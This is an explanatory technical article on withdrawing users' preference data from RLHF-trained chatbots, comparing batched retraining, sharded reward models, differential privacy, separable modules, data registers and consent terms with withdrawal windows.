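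Splitting by person has a disadvantage for rare subjects. If the user supplied 40 of the 50 comparisons on tenancy law, only one of the 20 reward models would learn much about it. Suppose that model scores the draft with the caveat one point higher and the other 19 score both drafts equally. The average lead is then 0.05 points, so the chatbot would barely learn the preference even if nobody withdrew.

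A developer can also group people by how likely they are to request deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated users in three countries with different deletion rates and put those most likely to request deletion into fewer, smaller shards. This reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that this grouping could make predictions less fair, since people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to request deletion. Separating paid raters from ordinary users would be safer, because the developer wouldn't have to guess anyone's background.

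### The chatbot still follows the old reward model

Retraining one reward model corrects the scores, but the chatbot has already learned from the old ones. The chatbot is a single model trained on the average score from all 20 reward models, so the developer can't replace one twentieth of it. The developer still has to repeat the reinforcement learning, as it would without shards. Sharding the chatbot as well would mean running 20 language models for every reply.

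A developer could instead avoid training the chatbot on the scores. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) have a fixed language model write several replies and use the reward model only to pick the best. They designed this for differential privacy, but it would suit sharding too. If the fixed model had never been trained on the user's data, new replies would be free of the user's influence as soon as the developer replaced the affected reward model.

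Writing eight drafts and keeping one would make every reply take about eight times as much computation, and ranking doesn't help if all eight are harmful. Anyone who obtained the language model without the reward model would have a chatbot that lacked whatever safety the ranking added.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy works in advance. It limits how much any one record can change the finished model, so less depends on whether the record stays. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $T$ of possible models, the training procedure $A$ must satisfy

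$$P\big(A(D) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(A(D') \in T\big) + \delta$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ is often called the privacy budget. When it is small, an observer can learn little from the model about whether a particular record was in the training data. The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, which calculates a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient above a set length and adds random noise to the total.

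Protection for each record can be nearly worthless to someone with 40 of them. Take $\delta$ as zero and remove the user's records one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_{40}$. Each step can change the probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so over the whole chain

$$P\big(A(D_0) \in T\big) \le e^{40\varepsilon}\, P\big(A(D_{40}) \in T\big)$$

As with unlearning, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 limits an observer who starts at even odds to 52% certainty about a single record. For all 40 records together, the observer's odds can rise by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55, which raises the limit to 98%. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the factor for all 40 is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. These are worst cases, and the actual leak may be far smaller, but the developer can't promise more protection than the bound guarantees.

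The remedy is to define $D$ and $D'$ as datasets that differ in everything one person contributed. The factor is then $e^{\varepsilon}$ whether the person has 4 records or 400. Training also has to change, for example by averaging each person's gradients before adding noise.

Even this doesn't cover 1,000 people leaving together. By the same reasoning, the bound for the group is $e^{1000\varepsilon}$, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.001 per person to bring it down to $e$. Each person is still protected individually, but the developer can no longer argue that the model would have been much the same without all 1,000. If most of them rated replies in one language, the model might have been very different without them.

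Differential privacy also doesn't remove any data, so it won't satisfy a user who wants 40 votes taken out. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that each record keeps a small influence unless $\varepsilon$ is zero, and that a model trained with $\varepsilon$ at zero can't learn from the data at all.

Strong protection for each person would make the model's behavior more stable when data is deleted. In the example about tracking a former partner's phone, one user's 40 comparisons determined whether the reward model favored refusal. With strong protection, no single user could have that much effect, so deleting their data couldn't flip the model's preference. But the model also couldn't have learned much from that user, so safety on a subject like this would have to come from many people or from data outside the private set.

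### How much quality private training costs

Protecting whole records makes the model less accurate and slows training. When Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with $\varepsilon$ at 16, a very loose privacy setting, the model ranked the human-preferred reply higher in 55% of test comparisons. Ordinary DPO reached 64%, and guessing would give 50%. Training with DP-SGD also took six times as long.

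Hiding only the vote lowers accuracy much less. Jiang and colleagues' own method randomizes each vote's push on the model. At the start of training, a vote normally pushes with a strength of 0.5. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, the strength becomes 1.08, and the push has a 73% chance of going in the right direction and a 27% chance of going in the wrong one. The average push is still 0.5, so the errors tend to cancel out over many votes. Accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 64.8% without privacy.

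This guarantee covers one pass through the data, and every further pass adds to $\varepsilon$. If the developer used votes in October and replayed them in January and May, their total $\varepsilon$ would be 3 instead of 1. Replay therefore weakens the differential privacy guarantee, unless the developer replays something other than the original votes.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) describes such a substitute. The method groups private comparisons by the kind of preference they express and trains a small private reward model on each group. A language model then writes five replies to each public prompt, and one of the reward models picks the best and worst to form a new comparison. The developer can reuse these synthetic comparisons for any number of later models without adding to $\varepsilon$, and could delete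 the originals.

On Anthropic's public comparisons with $\varepsilon$ at 2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the synthetic data beat the human-preferred reply in 56.5% of cases, compared with 38.7% for the same model trained on the real data without privacy protection. Much of this surprising advantage probably comes from the stronger language model that wrote the synthetic replies. Gao and Yang report that their method still beat private training on real data when both used the same prompts or the same model to write the replies. But in another test with $\varepsilon$ at 4, synthetic data with replies written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave worse results than the real data for two of three models.

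Membership inference on the original comparisons was close to guessing for models trained on the synthetic data, even when Gao and Yang added no noise. The protection against that attack therefore seems to come mainly from replacing the text. Their formal guarantee is per record, so the user with 40 comparisons again gets the weaker bound.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested per-person protection with 1,800 contributors, who each had 50 votes on summaries of Reddit posts. Flipping votes at random could hide all 50 of a person's votes with $\varepsilon$ at 3, but only by keeping each true vote 51.5% of the time, barely above chance. The paper's method instead averages each person's gradients, leaves out people whose average is far from most others', and adds noise to the rest.

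With $\varepsilon$ at 3, the resulting 2-billion-parameter model beat the version from before preference training in only 39% of comparisons, so the training had made it worse. With $\varepsilon$ at 8 it won 63%, but an $\varepsilon$ of 8 allows an observer to go from even odds to 99.97% certainty. Leaving out unusual contributors could also silence minorities, whose preferences may differ greatly from the majority's for good reason. The method protects only votes, so it would not protect the landlord's letter.

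*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) shows a similar trade-off for individual votes. Its private models won 53.0% of comparisons when $\varepsilon$ was 0.1 and 60.7% when it was 2, while ordinary DPO won 70.4%. The table lists these results together, but they are comparable only within a row because the studies used different models, data and measures.

| Study | What it protects | ε | With privacy | Without privacy |
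|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, DP-SGD | One whole record | 16 | 55% accuracy | 64% |
| Jiang and colleagues, own method | One vote | 1 | 63.6% accuracy | 64.8% |
| *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* | One vote | 2 | 60.7% wins | 70.4% |
| Gao and Yang | One whole record | 2 | 56.5% wins | 38.7%, on real data |
| Zhang and colleagues | All of one person's votes | 8 | 63% wins | Not compared here |

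Safety behavior has received less attention. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) compared three private training objectives on a safety preference dataset with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 and found that they performed about equally well. This comparison helps a developer choose among private methods, but it doesn't measure how much the noise reduces refusals.

Cho and Sun add noise only when training the reward model, and their guarantee covers the whole record. The guarantee also holds for anything the developer then does with that reward model, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. Reusing private prompts for reinforcement learning would break the guarantee, so the landlord's letter would have to stay out of that stage. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Cho and Sun's method worked better than earlier private methods at every privacy level they tried.

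### Modules that a developer can switch off

A developer could also train a separate part of the model on each contributor's data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of several modules. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text and froze it. For each of seven other datasets, such as news, code and academic papers, they then trained a new module alongside the frozen model. The modules never shared data, but each learned to work with the same public model, so they also worked reasonably well together.

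Across 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 with all the modules, a 24% improvement, although the abstract gives 41%. In a smaller version with four datasets, the combined model scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Removing a module takes no retraining and deletes everything that only that module learned, with one small exception. An optional last step tunes the router on public text chosen for its resemblance to each owner's data, so the router could keep a faint trace of a dataset after its module is gone. Skipping that step lowered the average score by only about a point.

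A module can still leak its training data while it is switched on. When prompted with the start of math documents from the training data, the math model on its own reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 1.6% of them. The combined model did so for 0.7%, and a model not trained on the data did so for 0.1%. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy.

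Separate modules work well for large contributors. If an annotation firm's contract ends, the developer can switch off that firm's module the same day. But the developer can't give each of 50,000 users a module with billions of weights. Users would have to share modules, and removing one person's data would mean retraining the shared module, much as it would with a shard.

Shared safety behavior is the hardest thing to separate. FlexOlmo's modules were trained on ordinary text, and its benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, math, code and writing, but not refusals. If a developer trained refusals into a separate module, switching it off to remove one contributor's data would remove refusals for everyone, and anyone who downloaded the model could delete the module. Refusals therefore belong in the shared part of the model. But then the developer can't remove the data behind them by switching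 off a module, so that data should come from people who are unlikely to withdraw it.

Even freezing the shared part of the model doesn't guarantee safe behavior. Fine-tuning on math alone has made models more willing to answer harmful requests, and a math module could have the same effect whenever the router uses it. The developer would have to test combinations of modules as well as each part, and seven optional modules have 128 possible combinations. Isolating harmful data in a removable module looks more promising. Shi and colleagues suggest training a separate module on toxic text, which researchers could use to detect toxicity and the developer could leave out of the public version.

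### Knowing whose comparison went where

All of these methods require the developer to know where a person's data went. The developer needs a register that lists, for each comparison, a code for the person who wrote the prompt, a code for the person who judged the replies, the terms each accepted, and every training run, test set and synthetic dataset that used the comparison. The entry for the user from Lyon would list the training run in October and the replay in January.

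The register also makes people easier to identify, so some researchers destroy the link between people and their data. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an experiment on cooperation, the researchers erase participants' IDs from the final dataset after paying them. This protects participants, but nobody can find a particular person's answers later. Erasing IDs works better for moves in a game than for chats, because what someone writes in a chat can identify them without an ID.

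As a compromise, the training team could see only codes, while a separate team or an outside firm holds the list that links codes to accounts and uses it only for deletion requests. The developer could also give each user a secret code for finding their rows, with no link to an account. This would protect privacy better, but users who lost their code could no longer have their data deleted.

Keeping preference data for only a short time reduces how much the developer has to trace. Suppose the developer repeats preference training every quarter, always from a checkpoint that predates any preference data, and uses only comparisons from the past 12 months. Each person's influence would then disappear within about 15 months of their last rating, even if they never asked for deletion. The developer would need enough new comparisons every year, and it would lose old ones on subjects that rarely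 come up.

The same schedule can handle withdrawals in batches. The developer can delete a person's rows as soon as it receives the request, because retraining, unlike approximate unlearning, doesn't need the data being removed. That data would still influence the old model for up to three months, plus the time it takes to train and test the new one.

### Terms that are honest about withdrawal

Deletion is hard to promise once data has spread, even for datasets collected with consent. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* collected feedback from 1,500 people under a form that let them withdraw their data within 14 days of submitting it. The researchers stored answers under numeric IDs and told participants that the answers would be published. Collection ended on December 22, 2023, so the last window closed in early January 2024. The paper appeared that April, so anyone who withdrew in time could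 be confident that no outsider had a copy.

PRISM's later terms are more generous but less clear. People can still ask for their data to be removed, and the researchers promise to act within 30 days of verifying the person's identity. They also promise not to update the dataset again, which is compatible with the first promise only if a removal doesn't count as an update. They say they collect no contact details, so participants would have to prove which ID is theirs in some other way. The terms prohibit users of the dataset from identifying participants, but don't require those users to delete entries that the researchers later remove.

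*BabelFake* (2026), a dataset for detecting faked videos, lets participants have their data removed from storage and future releases at any time, but its consent form says the researchers may be unable to recall copies already sent to others. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025), a study of how websites identify browsers, allowed withdrawal for two weeks. Its form said removal would be impossible after that because the researchers would have pseudonymized and analyzed the data. Pseudonymizing data doesn't by itself end a person's rights under the GDPR, so a chatbot company in Europe couldn't rely on the same explanation.

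A chatbot company could copy PRISM's waiting period by holding every new rating for 14 days before using it. Anyone who changed their mind in that time could withdraw completely, at almost no cost to the company. If someone withdrew later, the company could tell them when the next training run would leave their data out and which copies it couldn't recall.

The developer needs to collect safety-critical examples under terms that let it keep them. It can pay writers to invent examples and tell them before they start how long it will keep the work. Once it has paid them and no longer needs to know who wrote what, it could erase the link between writers and examples, as the cooperation study did. It would have to tell the writers in advance that they couldn't withdraw their examples after that. A contract can't cancel a person's legal rights over data that is still personal, so the developer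 should also divide the work among many writers. If at least ten people write about each subject and none supplies more than a tenth of the examples, the remaining examples will largely cover the gap when one person withdraws theirs.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it removes | Main cost | Effect on behavior | What a regulator can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batched retraining | All influence from the repeated stages | A preference training run per batch, and keeping other people's records | Only what the lost data taught | Code, training logs and the list of rows used |
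| Sharded reward models | Influence on the scores, but not on a chatbot already trained | 5% of reward training per request, and running 20 models | Weaker on rare subjects | Code, and which shard held the rows |
| Differential privacy per person | Nothing, but it limits influence in advance | Noise, and more data to make up for it | Lower quality, and rare preferences may be lost | A mathematical bound, if the code is correct |
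| Separable modules | Everything only the module learned | A larger model | Loses the module's specialty; effect on refusals unknown | That the module is gone and the shared part never used its data |

Batched retraining is the best choice for the developer with 1,000 requests a year. It removes the most, it doesn't weaken the model before anyone leaves, and monthly sharding would save hardly any computation. Sharding makes more sense for a company with a few hundred expert raters and two or three departures a year.

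Differential privacy gives the only mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about people who haven't made a request, including those who don't know the developer has their data. To protect the landlord, though, the protected unit would have to include every record that mentions them, whoever supplied it. Protecting each user's data separately wouldn't guarantee that coverage if several tenants had pasted in similar letters.

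A regulator cannot confirm from the weights alone that a developer has removed a person's data. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that authorities audit the code, which would show that the procedure is sound but not that the developer ran it on the right data. An auditor would also need to compare the register with the training logs, preferably logs that the developer deposited with a third party before the deletion request arrived.
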